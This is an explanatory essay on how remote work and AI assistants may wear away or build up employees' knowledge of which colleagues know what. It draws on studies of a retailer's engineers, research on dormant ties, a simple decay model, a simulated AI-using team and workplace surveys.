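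Engineers wrote less to each other when they could no longer talk in person. When the offices were open, engineers who sat with their teammates asked 48 percent more follow-up questions in their online reviews than those who didn't, and they got comments from a wider range of people. Both advantages disappeared when everyone began working from home. Talking in person seems to have made people more comfortable asking for help in writing.

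The wider range of reviewers is probably the result most relevant to the directory. An engineer who gets comments from five colleagues sees how more people think about code than one who keeps returning to the same reviewer. Like the players who divided tasks among software teammates, engineers have to try people out to discover what they are good at. However, Emanuel and colleagues did not test whether engineers with more reviewers knew more about their colleagues' skills.

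Engineers whose teammates were ten minutes away received no more feedback than those whose teammates were scattered across the country. Engineers in the same building also exchanged 14.5 percent less feedback when even one of their teammates was in another building. The company's teams mostly followed a rule of "one Zoom, all Zoom", which meant that everybody joined a meeting by video if one person could not attend in person.

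The loss fell mostly on people who had the most to learn. The table shows how many more comments per program were lost by engineers who had been sitting with their whole team than by similar engineers whose teams were already split.

| Engineers | Additional comments lost per program |
|---|---|
| All | 1.47 |
| New to the company | 2.03 |
| Younger | 2.47 |
| Women | 3.71 |
| Men | 1.01 |

The researchers found no detectable effect among engineers who were neither young nor new to the company. Women lost more than men, partly because they asked fewer people. After losing proximity, women received feedback from 14.7 percent fewer colleagues per program, while the number for men hardly changed.

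Helping colleagues left experienced engineers less time for their own work. Before the pandemic, senior engineers who sat with their teams wrote less code than senior engineers on distributed teams. The difference disappeared when the offices closed and returned when they reopened. If Tomas spends the afternoon explaining billing, he isn't writing code, so a company that counts only his code would conclude that he is more productive when colleagues can't reach him.

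People at Microsoft communicated more with their close colleagues after going remote, whereas teammates at the retailer gave each other less feedback. Both results can be true, because Yang and colleagues counted emails, messages and calls of every kind, while Emanuel and colleagues looked at one kind of help. People could send each other more messages about schedules while giving less advice about code. A company that used the number of messages to judge how well its teams were working might therefore miss a decline in advice.

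### Did contact recover when the offices reopened?

The retailer's records continue into 2024, after it had told employees to return. In 2022 it encouraged them to come in two days a week, and engineers averaged 0.6. In 2023 it called for three days, and engineers averaged 1.9. Most came in between Tuesday and Thursday, which made them more likely to meet.

Code quality improved more on teams whose members shared an office. After the three-day rule, engineers on these teams became 1.4 percentage points less likely than those on distributed teams to introduce a bug so serious that the company had to reverse the whole change. Such bugs occurred in about 3.5 percent of programs, so this is a large improvement. Engineers on the shared-office teams also became 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months. Newer and younger engineers gained about twice as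 much as average.

These results suggest that some of the benefits of contact return when people return to the office. But the data on feedback end in December 2020, so we can't tell whether the lost comments and the wider range of reviewers came back too. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the improvement in the code to proximity because engineers on different kinds of team did not diverge in this way while the offices were closed, but did once they were spending time together.

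Many engineers who returned to the office still had teammates elsewhere. Before the pandemic, 49 percent of engineers at the headquarters were on teams that sat in one building. After the reopening, only 25 percent were, because the company had hired more people who worked remotely or in other offices. According to *Employee innovation during office work, work from home and hybrid work* (2024), hybrid work can combine quiet days at home with good collaboration only if people are in the office at the same time as the colleagues they need.

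Hybrid schedules may also do less for ties between groups than for ties within teams. A manager can ask a team of eight to share a day in the office, but can't easily arrange for them to meet someone in finance whom none of them know. Chance meetings used to provide some of these introductions. The Microsoft data stop too early to show whether ties between groups recovered, and the retailer's measures mostly concern teammates.

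The engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together still wrote better code after everyone went remote, so what people learn from colleagues can outlast the contact. A company that loses this contact may therefore not notice the full effect for some years, until engineers who never had much of it make up most of the staff.

### When people leave

Turnover ends contact more abruptly. If Tomas resigns, his colleagues need to find out who now understands billing and what his replacement is good at. In 2007, Kyle Lewis and colleagues reported that groups whose membership had changed kept dividing up knowledge in a way that no longer fitted their members.

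Suppose Tomas's replacement, Ana, is an expert on databases and knows little about billing. Her teammates may give her the billing questions anyway, because the person in her job has always handled them. She struggles with them while somebody else tries to fix a database problem that she could have solved in ten minutes. The team still has an orderly division of work, and everyone may agree on it, but it no longer matches what the team members know.

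Baumann (2001), in *The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change*, considered how a change in membership might affect a group's transactive memory. The change might do no harm by itself, or people might no longer know who the expert is. Experts might also become unsure whether they are still the best at their subject in the new group, and so stop concentrating on it. Even members who stayed and kept their skills would then become less useful to the others.

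Replacing everyone might sometimes do less damage than replacing one person. In the radio experiments, students whose groups were completely reshuffled did no worse than students who had trained alone. They knew their partners were new and had no old arrangement to rely on, but a team that loses only Tomas can carry on as though little has changed.

A directory can therefore fail because people forget, or because they remember something that is no longer true. Lack of contact might contribute to both, but Lewis's groups made this mistake while still working together, and contact alone did not correct it. Somebody has to notice that Ana knows databases and change who gets which questions.

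### Contacts that keep their value

The decline in contact would be more alarming if relationships lost their value soon after people stopped talking. *Dormant Ties* (Levin, Walter and Murnighan, 2011) tested whether they do. The researchers asked 224 executives studying for MBAs in the United States and Canada to get back in touch with two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one they had once been close to and one they had known only slightly. The executives asked both for help with an important project at work, preferably by telephone or in person.

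The advice compared well with what the executives got from their current contacts. People they had once been close to were especially useful, combining the usual benefits of close colleagues, such as trust and a shared perspective, with new information and little demand on the executives' time. Levin and colleagues had expected this because people continue to learn while they are out of touch. If Tomas moves to another company for four years, he may learn about payment systems that nobody at his old company has used.

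The researchers also found no difference between contacts out of touch for three years and those out of touch for longer. Walter, Levin and Murnighan (2015), in *Selecting the Most Valuable (vs. Most Preferred) Dormant Ties*, report that revived contacts can provide nearly the same five benefits that Cross and Sproull found when people consulted colleagues.

This is consistent with Burt's figures, because he counted a tie as decayed when two people no longer had frequent business contact, which is roughly how a tie becomes dormant. By that measure, his bankers lost 92 percent of their new bridges within a year, but they may still have been able to call some of those people later. However, many of these bridges were probably never close relationships, and Levin and colleagues found the greatest benefits in relationships that had once been close.

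The executives also chose whom to call. Adults accumulate thousands of contacts, according to Levin and colleagues, and actively maintain no more than one or two hundred. Picking two promising people from that pool is likely to produce better advice than calling a neglected contact at random. The result shows that some old ties are valuable, but it is weaker evidence about the average one. An instructor also asked the executives to make the calls, which many might never have thought to do otherwise.

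To choose well, the executives must have remembered roughly what their old contacts knew. This is some evidence that directory entries can remain useful for years without any contact. How long they last probably depends on what they describe. The engineer's belief that Tomas is a careful programmer who understands payments may still be right in ten years, but her belief that he looks after the billing code could be wrong by next spring. Executives seeking advice on a project could rely on the first kind of belief, but someone with a broken invoice needs to know who looks after the billing code now.

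### Losing a place to meet and losing a reason to ask

When offices closed, people lost a place to meet but still had the same questions. The engineer still had to write to Tomas about her invoices, which kept them in touch. If an AI assistant answers her instead, she doesn't need to write to him, so for that question AI reduces contact more than remote work did.

Remote work, however, removed much of the everyday contact that AI leaves in place. An engineer who takes all her billing questions to an assistant can still sit near Tomas, hear him complain about failed payments and meet his new colleague at lunch. If people learn who knows what mostly from such moments, switching to AI should harm that knowledge less than closing the office. Leonardi's marketing employees learned a good deal about each other just by seeing messages, which gives this some support.

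The answer depends partly on whether one kind of contact encourages another. At the retailer, engineers who met in person also asked more questions online. If the effect runs in both directions, an engineer who stops asking Tomas about billing might talk to him less at lunch, because they have less in common to discuss. But seeing him at lunch might keep her asking him about the problems that her assistant handles badly. The retailer's data can't distinguish these possibilities, because the researchers observed what happened when people lost a shared workplace, not when they had less need to ask each other questions.

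The harm to code quality is also hard to generalize to AI assistants. Engineers who were separated from their teammates lost feedback and got nothing to replace it, whereas someone who asks an assistant gets an answer and perhaps a code review. She could therefore learn less about her colleagues and still write better code.

The effects on other people seem more likely to carry over. At Microsoft, employees' contact depended as much on where their colleagues worked as on where they themselves worked, and at the retailer, one distant teammate reduced feedback among the rest. Questions also tell the person being asked what the asker is doing, so if most of Tomas's colleagues turn to an assistant, he will hear less about their work even if he never uses one. He may be glad of the extra time, as the retailer's senior engineers probably were, and his manager will see that he writes more code.

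Remote work and AI may also affect newcomers in a similar way. Someone who has been at a company for fifteen years can stop asking colleagues questions and still know dozens of people to call when an assistant fails. A new graduate has no such contacts, and an assistant now answers the simple questions through which she would have met many of her colleagues.

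## By what steps could AI wear this knowledge away or build it up?

When someone asks an AI assistant instead of a colleague, the asker, the expert and any bystanders can lose a chance to learn about each other. AI could also make people specialize faster than their colleagues can follow. But it could build up knowledge of who knows what by freeing time for colleagues, making experts more useful to them and introducing strangers to each other. Most of these effects are still hypothetical. Meske and colleagues note that researchers have not yet shown how transactive memory works in practice when people use generative AI.

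### What the people around a question miss

If the engineer asks the assistant instead of Tomas, she may miss a chance to find out that she is wrong about what he does. Suppose she thinks he handles billing, but he moved to another team in June. If she asks him, he tells her so and sends her to his successor, so she learns who handles billing now. If the assistant fixes her invoices, she still thinks Tomas does. People often discover such mistakes only by acting on them, so the mistakes last longer when an assistant saves people from asking the wrong person.

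Tomas loses sight of what other people find difficult. In the McCombs School of Business's *Smart Machines Can Make Organizations Less Smart*, an information systems researcher compares learning in organizations to mentoring, where the student keeps doubting and questioning and the mentor learns too. If six people ask Tomas about double invoices in one month, he will probably suspect a fault in the code. If an assistant answers them separately instead, nobody notices that they had the same problem unless someone studies its logs. Tomas's skill may also fade. The University of Passau's *Study on knowledge loss due to AI* describes research by Jin Gerlach and Don Lange, who argue that employees forget expertise they use less often because AI does the task.

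When people ask an AI instead of a colleague, bystanders lose a chance to learn who knows what. *Dynamic Models of Appraisal Networks Explaining Collective Learning* (2016) describes how team members' ideas of who knows what become more accurate and more alike as they watch each other work. If forty people stop seeing each other's questions, their ideas could become less accurate and less alike.

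Bystanders may also learn less about their colleagues from what they do see. In *Workers Better — And Organizations Worse*, Edward Anderson, who studies operations management at the University of Texas at Austin, describes watching a supply chain consultant use AI to generate 7,000 lines of code in five minutes. The consultant is a poor programmer by his own admission, but a colleague who saw only the code might think he programs well. At the financial company that Leonardi studied, a long and knowledgeable message was decent evidence that its author understood the subject. It is weaker evidence if an AI assistant may have written it, and readers who don't allow for this will misjudge who knows what.

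The engineer has little reason to think about any of this when she chooses between Tomas and the assistant, because she gets a quick answer while Tomas and the bystanders bear much of the loss. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar problem with knowledge of subjects rather than of who knows what. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of investors, who need to understand stocks and bonds in general as well as their own circumstances. When people learn something for themselves, they also add to what the community knows. AI improves their decisions today but replaces some of that effort, so the community's knowledge can shrink in the long run. Questions between colleagues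 may work the same way, because each one can improve a directory that other people also use.

### Specializing faster than colleagues can follow

A group benefits when its members specialize, but Anderson argues that AI can take this too far. People may get better at their own tasks so quickly that they no longer understand each other's work, or even know who knows what. For example, the engineer might use AI to master invoice layouts in a month without learning anything about payments. When a second invoice appears, she doesn't recognize it as a payments problem, so she may not realize she should ask Tomas, even if she remembers that he understands payments.

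In Anderson's second mechanism, AI takes over tasks that used to build shared knowledge. For example, an assistant drafts the release plan that the engineer and Tomas used to work out together.

People can overspecialize without AI, though AI could speed up the process. Anderson and Lewis (2005), in *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, simulated how groups learn and concluded that a transactive memory system can cause overspecialization. As long as everyone can rely on Tomas for billing, nobody else has to learn about it, and his colleagues may eventually know too little to discuss it with him.

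AI could also build this knowledge up. *The Cybernetic Teammate* considers how generative AI might spread knowledge and weaken the barriers between departments by helping employees contribute in areas where they lack expertise. An engineer who solves simple payment problems with an assistant's help may pick up enough vocabulary to follow what a payments specialist says. But if everyone can do a little of everything, it becomes harder to tell from their work who the specialists are.

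### How AI could build the directory

The simplest benefit would be saved time. Annunziata and colleagues cite research by Ferino and colleagues that lists fewer interruptions as an advantage of AI for software developers and fewer opportunities for mentoring as a disadvantage. An avoided interruption may often be a missed chance for mentoring, as when a junior engineer doesn't knock on Tomas's door and he works through the afternoon undisturbed. The directory benefits only if he spends some of the time he saves on colleagues. At the online retailer, senior engineers who no longer sat with their teams wrote more code instead.

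The survey by Annunziata and colleagues, which covered 152 software professionals who used AI, gives the hopeful view some support. In work that involved seeking and sharing expertise, respondents who had adopted AI more fully also consulted their peers more, and those who consulted their peers more reported less isolated knowledge and fewer mismatches of expertise. In coordinating work, AI adoption had no link with how often people interacted. The survey can't show that AI caused the extra consultation, because developers who enjoy talking to colleagues about their tools may have been more eager to try AI.

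AI might also make each conversation with an expert more useful. An engineer who has already ruled out the obvious causes can bring Tomas a sharper question, and he can use an assistant to find the old ticket he half remembers. A hard question probably reveals more about his expertise than an easy one that a dozen people could have answered. If employees asked experts half as many questions, the company could therefore lose much less than half of what people learned from asking. Innovative Human Capital's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI* describes a randomized experiment in which an assistant with access to company knowledge made employees more central in networks of collaboration and knowledge sharing. More useful conversations may help explain that result.

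Some questions will probably keep going to people because AI tools hold only part of what an expert knows. Sundaresan borrows a distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. The first is background a person could explain in conversation, such as why Tomas chose to retry failed payments. The second is bodily skill, and the third is knowledge that a group holds only collectively. Sundaresan expects an AI tool's memory of someone's work to capture traces of the first kind and nothing of the other two.

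Referrals to strangers could also start new connections between groups. The engineer's colleagues mostly know the same people she does, whereas an assistant that searches the whole company's documents could name a refunds specialist in finance whom none of them has met. But it can only name people whose work has left a written record, and it may send everyone to the same few.

### Will people remember the referral?

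A referral adds to the engineer's own directory only if she remembers it. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) ran four experiments and found that when people expected to have access to information later, they remembered less of it and more about where to find it.

One of the four experiments, which tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet, has failed to replicate. In the original, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. They then named the colors of words on a screen while keeping a six-digit number in mind. People are slower to name the color of a word that is already on their mind, because the word distracts them more. After hard questions, the students were especially slow to name the colors of words such as "Google".

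Camerer and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2018 as part of a large replication project. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The researchers found no reliable effect in their first round of participants, or after a second round brought the total to 234. Sparrow objected that they had shown words repeatedly, asked people to memorize a number only once per block of words, and used outdated computer terms.

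A 2019 Berlin study, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, took these objections into account. It used newer words, showed each one once and gave people a fresh number before every word. It still found no effect, and its data were about five times more likely without an effect than with one. The paper also questions the original analysis, whose main result rested on four of the words, chosen for no stated reason.

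These failures concern a brief mental association between hard questions and the internet, not the finding that matters for directories, which is that people remember where information is instead of the information itself. Later research supports part of that finding. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that people remembered information less well if a computer had saved it than if it had been deleted, but only after a practice round had shown them that saving was reliable. The Hechinger Report describes another 2021 paper in which people who searched for information online learned less than people who read the same information on a screen.

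So people seem to remember less when they trust a computer to keep something for them. If this also applies to colleagues' names, people who use a reliable assistant would learn less about who knows what than people who use an unreliable one, because they would have less need to remember whom it named. However, none of these experiments tested memory for colleagues' expertise, and a name on a screen is easier to forget than a specialist who spent half an hour on your problem. Engineers should therefore remember more from a referral that leads to a conversation than from one they only read.

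*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined earlier studies and found that people with a larger knowledge base were less susceptible to these effects. If directories work similarly, newcomers would again be at greater risk than people who already know many of their colleagues.

Of the Berlin participants who said what they would normally do with a hard general knowledge question, 73 percent would look it up online and only 18 percent would ask someone. An assistant that takes over such questions mostly replaces a search engine and does the directory little harm. But a public search engine could never explain the company's own billing code, so the engineer had to ask someone or search internal documents. An assistant with access to those documents can answer questions that used to go to Tomas.

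### How fast would the directory decay?

The size of any loss depends on how fast contact corrects wrong beliefs and how fast right ones go out of date. A simple model with assumed numbers illustrates this.

Take a fixed list of facts about which colleagues know what, and let A be the share that an employee has right. If she has forgotten a colleague, that counts as being wrong about him. Each month, contact corrects a fraction c of her wrong beliefs, while a fraction s of her right ones become wrong because colleagues move or learn new things. The monthly change in her accuracy is then

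c(1 − A) − sA

Accuracy stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens when A = c/(c + s). For example, if c is 0.20 and s is 0.05, accuracy stops changing at 80 percent. At that level, contact corrects a fifth of the 20 percent she has wrong, or 4 percentage points, while a twentieth of the 80 percent she has right goes out of date, which is also 4 points.

| Assumed situation | c | s | Accuracy settles at |
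|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Contact corrects half as much | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Contact corrects a quarter as much | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Contact corrects a quarter as much, but AI referrals correct another 5% of wrong beliefs a month | 0.10 in total | 0.05 | 67% |
| Contact is unchanged, but colleagues' expertise changes twice as fast | 0.20 | 0.10 | 67% |

Halving contact reduces accuracy by less than half, because when people have more wrong beliefs, each remaining conversation can correct more of them. The last row shows that rapid specialization could do as much harm as halving contact, even if people talked as much as ever, because their directories would go out of date sooner.

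A good directory is also more useful in a fast-changing company. Argote and Ren (2012) cite a 2006 simulation in which transactive memory systems were more valuable when problems changed and knowledge became obsolete than when problems stayed the same. AI could therefore make the directory harder to maintain just as people need it more.

The loss would take time to appear. If c drops from 0.20 to 0.05, accuracy falls from 80 percent toward 50. It is 77 percent after one month and 72 percent after three, when only about a quarter of the eventual fall has happened. After a year it is 58 percent. A three-month experiment would miss most of the damage, and with a rough measure of accuracy it might detect none. Recovery is faster in this model. If contact returned to its old level once accuracy had reached 50 percent, accuracy would regain more than half of the loss within three months.

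This version assumes that people have the same amount of useful contact however little they know about each other. Borgatti and Cross's results suggest a loop in which a poorer directory would also reduce contact. Setting c equal to kA, where k is a constant, includes this loop, and accuracy then settles at 1 − s/k. With k at 0.25, accuracy again starts at 80 percent, but if k falls by three quarters, accuracy eventually sinks to 20 percent instead of 50.

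That would take many years. After three months, accuracy would be about 72 percent with or without the loop, so a company could not tell from early measurements whether it was heading for a moderate or a severe loss.

### A simulated team over five years

In *AI-Human Learning Systems* (*Strategic Organization*, 2026), Patrick Figge, Edward Anderson and Kyle Lewis simulated a team that uses AI, building on earlier work with software engineering teams. The McCombs School of Business's *AI: Not Always a Team Player* explains that the simulation follows how individual, collective and AI knowledge interact over five years. Individual knowledge helps people do their own jobs, and collective knowledge helps them understand the joint task and what their teammates are doing. Each is a stock that grows when learning adds to it faster than forgetting reduces it.

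As Anderson and the school describe the simulation, these stocks affect each other in several steps:

1. AI helps people get better at their own jobs, and at first the whole team learns more as a result.
2. People become so specialized that they have trouble talking to teammates about their work. Collective learning slows down, while forgetting continues.
3. People also learn from what the team knows collectively. As that stock shrinks, individual learning slows too, and the team becomes less productive.

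With typical settings, productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, more than the team could have achieved without AI. It began to fall after only six months, and three years later it had fallen to three times the starting level.

After five weeks, long before its productivity fell, the simulated team was already forgetting collective knowledge faster than it gained it. Productivity kept rising for almost five months after that while the stock of collective knowledge shrank, so a manager who watched only the team's output would have seen only improvement.

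The decline depends on three assumptions the researchers made about people: specialization makes teammates communicate less, shared knowledge fades unless they renew it, and individuals learn more slowly without it. If people who use AI keep talking to each other as much as before, the first assumption is wrong and much of the decline should disappear. Some might remain if AI took over the tasks through which the team used to build shared knowledge. In the survey by Annunziata and colleagues, greater AI adoption went with more consultation, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption, though the survey shows only how people answered at one time.

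The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Annunziata and colleagues cite studies in which developers with AI completed up to 26 percent more tasks. Newer tools can do far more, but a 12.5-fold gain for a whole team still depends on the chosen settings. The final figure also compares the team with its own starting point. A team without AI would have learned something over the same years, so a threefold gain could leave the AI team either ahead of it or behind. Collective knowledge includes more than the directory, so the fall in productivity doesn't translate into a fall in directory accuracy.

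*A Dynamic Model of Individual and Collective Learning Amid Disruption*, an earlier simulation study, suggests why the balance between individual and collective learning matters. It modeled disruptions such as staff turnover, reorganizations and natural disasters. Disrupting individual learning could benefit an organization in the long run, whereas disrupting collective learning hurt it in both the short and long run. In the simulation by Figge and colleagues, AI speeds up individual learning at first and then disrupts collective learning.

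Anderson also expects AI to shrink teams. He told the McCombs School of Business that three or four people might replace a team of five to seven, with each person managing three or four agents. Members of a seven-person team have 42 sets of beliefs about each other to maintain, compared with 12 in a four-person team. The smaller team would find it easier to know each other's expertise, though its members would also have to learn what as many as 16 agents can do. If one of the four leaves, the team loses a larger share of what it knows.

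Anderson suggests that teams might protect collective knowledge by spending more time in meetings or by having people swap duties from time to time. But in the simple model, swapping duties raises s as well as c. If Tomas spends six months in finance, he learns what people there know and they learn about him, but other colleagues' beliefs about his job go out of date.

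## Are workers asking AI instead of colleagues?

Many workers report that they now ask AI questions they once asked a colleague. But surveys have mostly counted how many workers do this at all, so they reveal little about how many questions now go to AI instead of a colleague. Records of emails and meetings don't rely on workers' memory as surveys do, but they don't show who asked whom.

### Inside an AI company

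The most detailed account comes from early adopters of AI. In August 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). One of the more prominent themes in the interviews was that Claude had become the first place people took questions they used to ask colleagues.

One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude, but they also asked far more questions than before, so the number going to colleagues fell by less than those percentages suggest. Suppose an engineer used to ask her colleagues 20 questions a month. She now asks 60, and 85 percent of them go to an assistant. Her colleagues still get nine, down by just over half.

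Another employee depended on the team 80 percent less, but called the remaining 20 percent crucial and still talked to people about it. Anthropic describes this as a filter in which Claude handles routine questions and colleagues get those that are complex, strategic or dependent on context.

A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers from AI and learned faster. A junior engineer who asks AI how payments work could learn it sooner than she would have from a senior colleague, but learn less about what that colleague knows.

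About half of the interviewees reported no change in how their teams collaborated. Some of them may still have asked colleagues fewer questions, since a person thinking of weekly meetings could report no change even if the quick questions between meetings had disappeared. AI also brought some people together. One engineer said that work that used to take a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising now took a couple of hours in a working session, with colleagues there to give feedback.

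These employees are not typical. They work for the company that sells Claude, their answers were not anonymous, and the interviewers took the first 53 people who responded, who may have had stronger opinions than the rest. Anthropic warns that the findings probably don't apply to other organizations. The best models available at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so employees may now take some of their harder questions to AI as well.

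### What the surveys asked

Four larger surveys reached workers in ordinary companies. MyIQ, which offers intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026, according to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States and published the results in Harvard Business Review in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) reports many of the figures from that survey.

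The consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne ran an earlier and larger study, which covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries in 2025, according to teaiops' *Why AI-Empowered Teams Cooperate Less*. SurveyMonkey (2026) and the broadcaster CNBC also surveyed workers about AI.

The results range from 6 to 74 percent, largely because the surveys asked different things.

| Survey | Who the figure describes | What they reported | Share |
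|---|---|---|---|
| MyIQ | Employees who regularly use AI | They ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague | 74% |
| KPMG and Melbourne | Employees | They use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues | 50% |
| BetterUp and Stanford | US desk workers | Teammates come to them less often because they go to AI first | 49% |
| BetterUp and Stanford | US desk workers | They habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues | 20% |
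| SurveyMonkey | Workers who use AI | They go to AI first when they encounter a task | 6% |

MyIQ's 74 percent leaves out everyone who seldom or never uses AI. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 58 percent of employees in the KPMG study regularly used AI at work. If both figures held for the same workforce, about 43 percent of all employees would be asking a chatbot some questions they would otherwise ask colleagues. In MyIQ's figure, someone who does this once a month also counts the same as someone who does it ten times a day.

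The KPMG figure may describe only employees who use AI. If it covered all employees, close to nine in ten regular users would have to be using AI instead of collaborating. "Collaborating" is also a broad term that could mean asking one question or writing a whole report together.

The lowest figure is consistent with the others. In SurveyMonkey's sample, 58 percent of AI users try to solve a problem themselves before they turn to AI. An engineer who tries on her own, then asks an assistant, and only then considers asking Tomas would not count as going to AI first, but Tomas would still hear from her less.

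BetterUp found that only a fifth of workers habitually choose AI, while almost half say that their teammates do. These figures can both be true because each worker has several teammates. If one worker in five habitually goes to AI first, someone with three teammates has about a 49 percent chance that at least one of them does. The close match is a coincidence, since many people have more than three teammates, but the calculation shows that a minority can change what most people experience. Respondents also had to guess why they were getting fewer questions. A teammate who stopped asking might have been using AI or might have learned the answers.

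Some of MyIQ's other survey questions come closer to measuring how much contact changed. Of the workers surveyed, 59 percent said they asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before they used AI. A second opinion is a form of validation, one of the five benefits that Cross and Sproull identified.

MyIQ also asked about something close to the directory. Forty-six percent said they knew less about how their colleagues think and approach problems, and 43 percent found their peers harder to read professionally. However, Leonardi's results suggest that people may be poor judges of such changes. Knowing how a colleague thinks is also different from knowing their areas of expertise.

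MyIQ cautions that its findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships". Without a comparison group, the survey can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes over the same period. For example, 48 percent reported fewer spontaneous conversations, and some of them may have moved to a remote job or lost colleagues to layoffs.

### Trust and coordination

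The BetterUp survey also found that trust and coordination between teammates "seemed to erode" as people used AI more in place of each other (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *AI can weaken relationships between people*). Werdmuller puts the drop at 20 percent or more.

A single survey can only compare different people, so it can't show that trust declined over time, which the word "erode" implies. Low trust could also lead to AI use, because an engineer who doubts her teammates' answers has a good reason to ask an assistant. Or something else could explain both, such as working in a team spread over several time zones, where people may coordinate badly and use AI more because their colleagues are asleep.

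BetterUp's finding concerns people who use AI in place of a teammate, while the survey by Annunziata and colleagues found that fuller AI adoption went with more consultation. Both can be true, because an engineer can use AI all day to write tests and still take her questions to a colleague. A company that tracked only how much its staff used AI would not know whether they were using it in place of colleagues.

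BetterUp also found that 71 percent of daily AI users rated their team as highly specialized, compared with 56 percent of infrequent users. SmarterArticles reports that the researchers considered this a false impression created by working with a tool that seems to know everything. But the impression could be partly true if AI makes people specialize faster, as Anderson expects.

People who replaced teammates with AI reported less trust and coordination, while people who used AI daily reported more specialization. This combination is unusual, because these three traits resemble the signs in Lewis's questionnaire, which should appear together. The two groups overlap at best, so the pattern is only a hint, but it fits a team whose members know different things and have trouble using what the others know.

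### Emails and meetings

Software records can show what people did without relying on their memory. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers, chosen at random, got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant inside the email, meeting and document programs they already used. The researchers then followed most of them for about six months.

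Before the experiment, workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that time by 1.3 hours. Many people with access seldom used the tool, so the researchers also estimated its effect on those who used it in at least half of the weeks. These regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31 percent. Time in scheduled meetings did not clearly change.

Workers using Copilot spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as before, roughly 14 a week. They probably got through the same mail faster, rather than asking colleagues fewer questions. Copilot can save time by summarizing a long exchange or drafting a reply without replacing messages to colleagues.

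The steady number of replies doesn't show that people kept asking questions, either. Dillon and colleagues counted conversations in which a worker received an email and answered it. If the engineer gets Copilot and stops writing to Tomas, he has fewer emails to answer, but the number she answers may barely change. Her colleagues have little new reason to stop writing to her, because few of them have Copilot. The median worker in the experiment had only one close coworker with access.

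The researchers also couldn't read what anyone wrote. Their measures of time and activity left out chat messages and unscheduled calls, where workers might naturally ask a quick question, so the engineer could have stopped messaging Tomas altogether without affecting the results.

Dillon and colleagues conclude that workers changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they managed their inboxes, and kept those that depended on other people, such as meetings. By this reasoning, asking colleagues questions should be among the first habits to change, because the engineer doesn't need anyone's agreement to ask AI instead of Tomas.

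A more recent survey of software developers also found little change in emails and meetings. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Fast and Spurious*, surveyed 415 practitioners, most with more than five years of experience. They asked about the number of meetings, time in meetings, emails written and time spent answering email. On each measure, more than 70 percent of frequent AI users reported no change.

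Here too, the researchers didn't ask about going to colleagues with questions. A developer who used to ask Tomas about a failed payment and now asks an AI assistant could truthfully report no change on all four. Afroz and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers who relied on AI asked each other fewer questions and shared fewer solutions.

AI may also increase one kind of contact. In their survey, 25.1 percent of frequent AI users reported contributing to more code reviews, compared with 9.8 percent of the others. More reviews could help engineers learn about each other's work, although some developers complained that they spent the extra time correcting what a colleague's AI had written.

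### Which questions are moving?

The effect on an organization's knowledge of who knows what depends on whether workers ask AI general questions, such as what a common database error means, or questions about their own company.

Many of the questions that workers have moved to AI so far seem to be general ones. In the KPMG study, 70 percent used free public AI tools for work and only 42 percent used tools their employer provided. A free public tool usually can't search a company's files, so it can't tell the engineer why her company's customers are getting two invoices unless she pastes in the relevant material. Afroz and colleagues also found that frequent AI users spent less time searching the web for information about their work, which suggests that they now ask AI some questions they used to type into a search engine.

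Workers often use AI for tasks other than finding facts. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) sorted more than 100,000 conversations with Copilot and classed 49 percent as cognitive work and only 15 percent as finding information. Some of the cognitive work probably replaced work people would have done alone, and some may have replaced a colleague's help with thinking through a problem, though we can't tell that from the records.

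When an AI assistant can read a company's files, workers also ask it questions about the company that they would otherwise ask colleagues. At Anthropic, 42 percent of surveyed employees used Claude every day to understand existing code. Much of that code belongs to the company, and before Claude, an engineer who didn't understand it would often have looked for whoever wrote it.

Anthropic's staff generally didn't use Claude for strategy or for design decisions that depended on knowing the organization. One employee said they knew a lot about how their team's code worked that Claude wouldn't know by default, and that explaining it could take longer than doing the task.

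So the most important factor may be whether somebody has written the answer down where the assistant can find it. The table applies this to three questions the engineer might have about her invoices.

| Question | Where she can find the answer | Is this kind of question moving to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| What does this database error mean? | In public documentation | Yes, though AI often replaces a web search |
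| Why does our code retry failed payments? | In the code and old support tickets | Yes, where an assistant can search them |
| Will finance accept a correction after the month has closed? | In the heads of a few people in finance | Probably much less |

The second row matters most for the directory, because such questions used to lead to a particular expert and an assistant can now answer many of them. How many depends partly on which company data the assistant can access. Employees at two firms could be equally keen to use AI, but if only one firm has connected its assistant to its code and support tickets, only that firm's experts will stop getting questions about that material.

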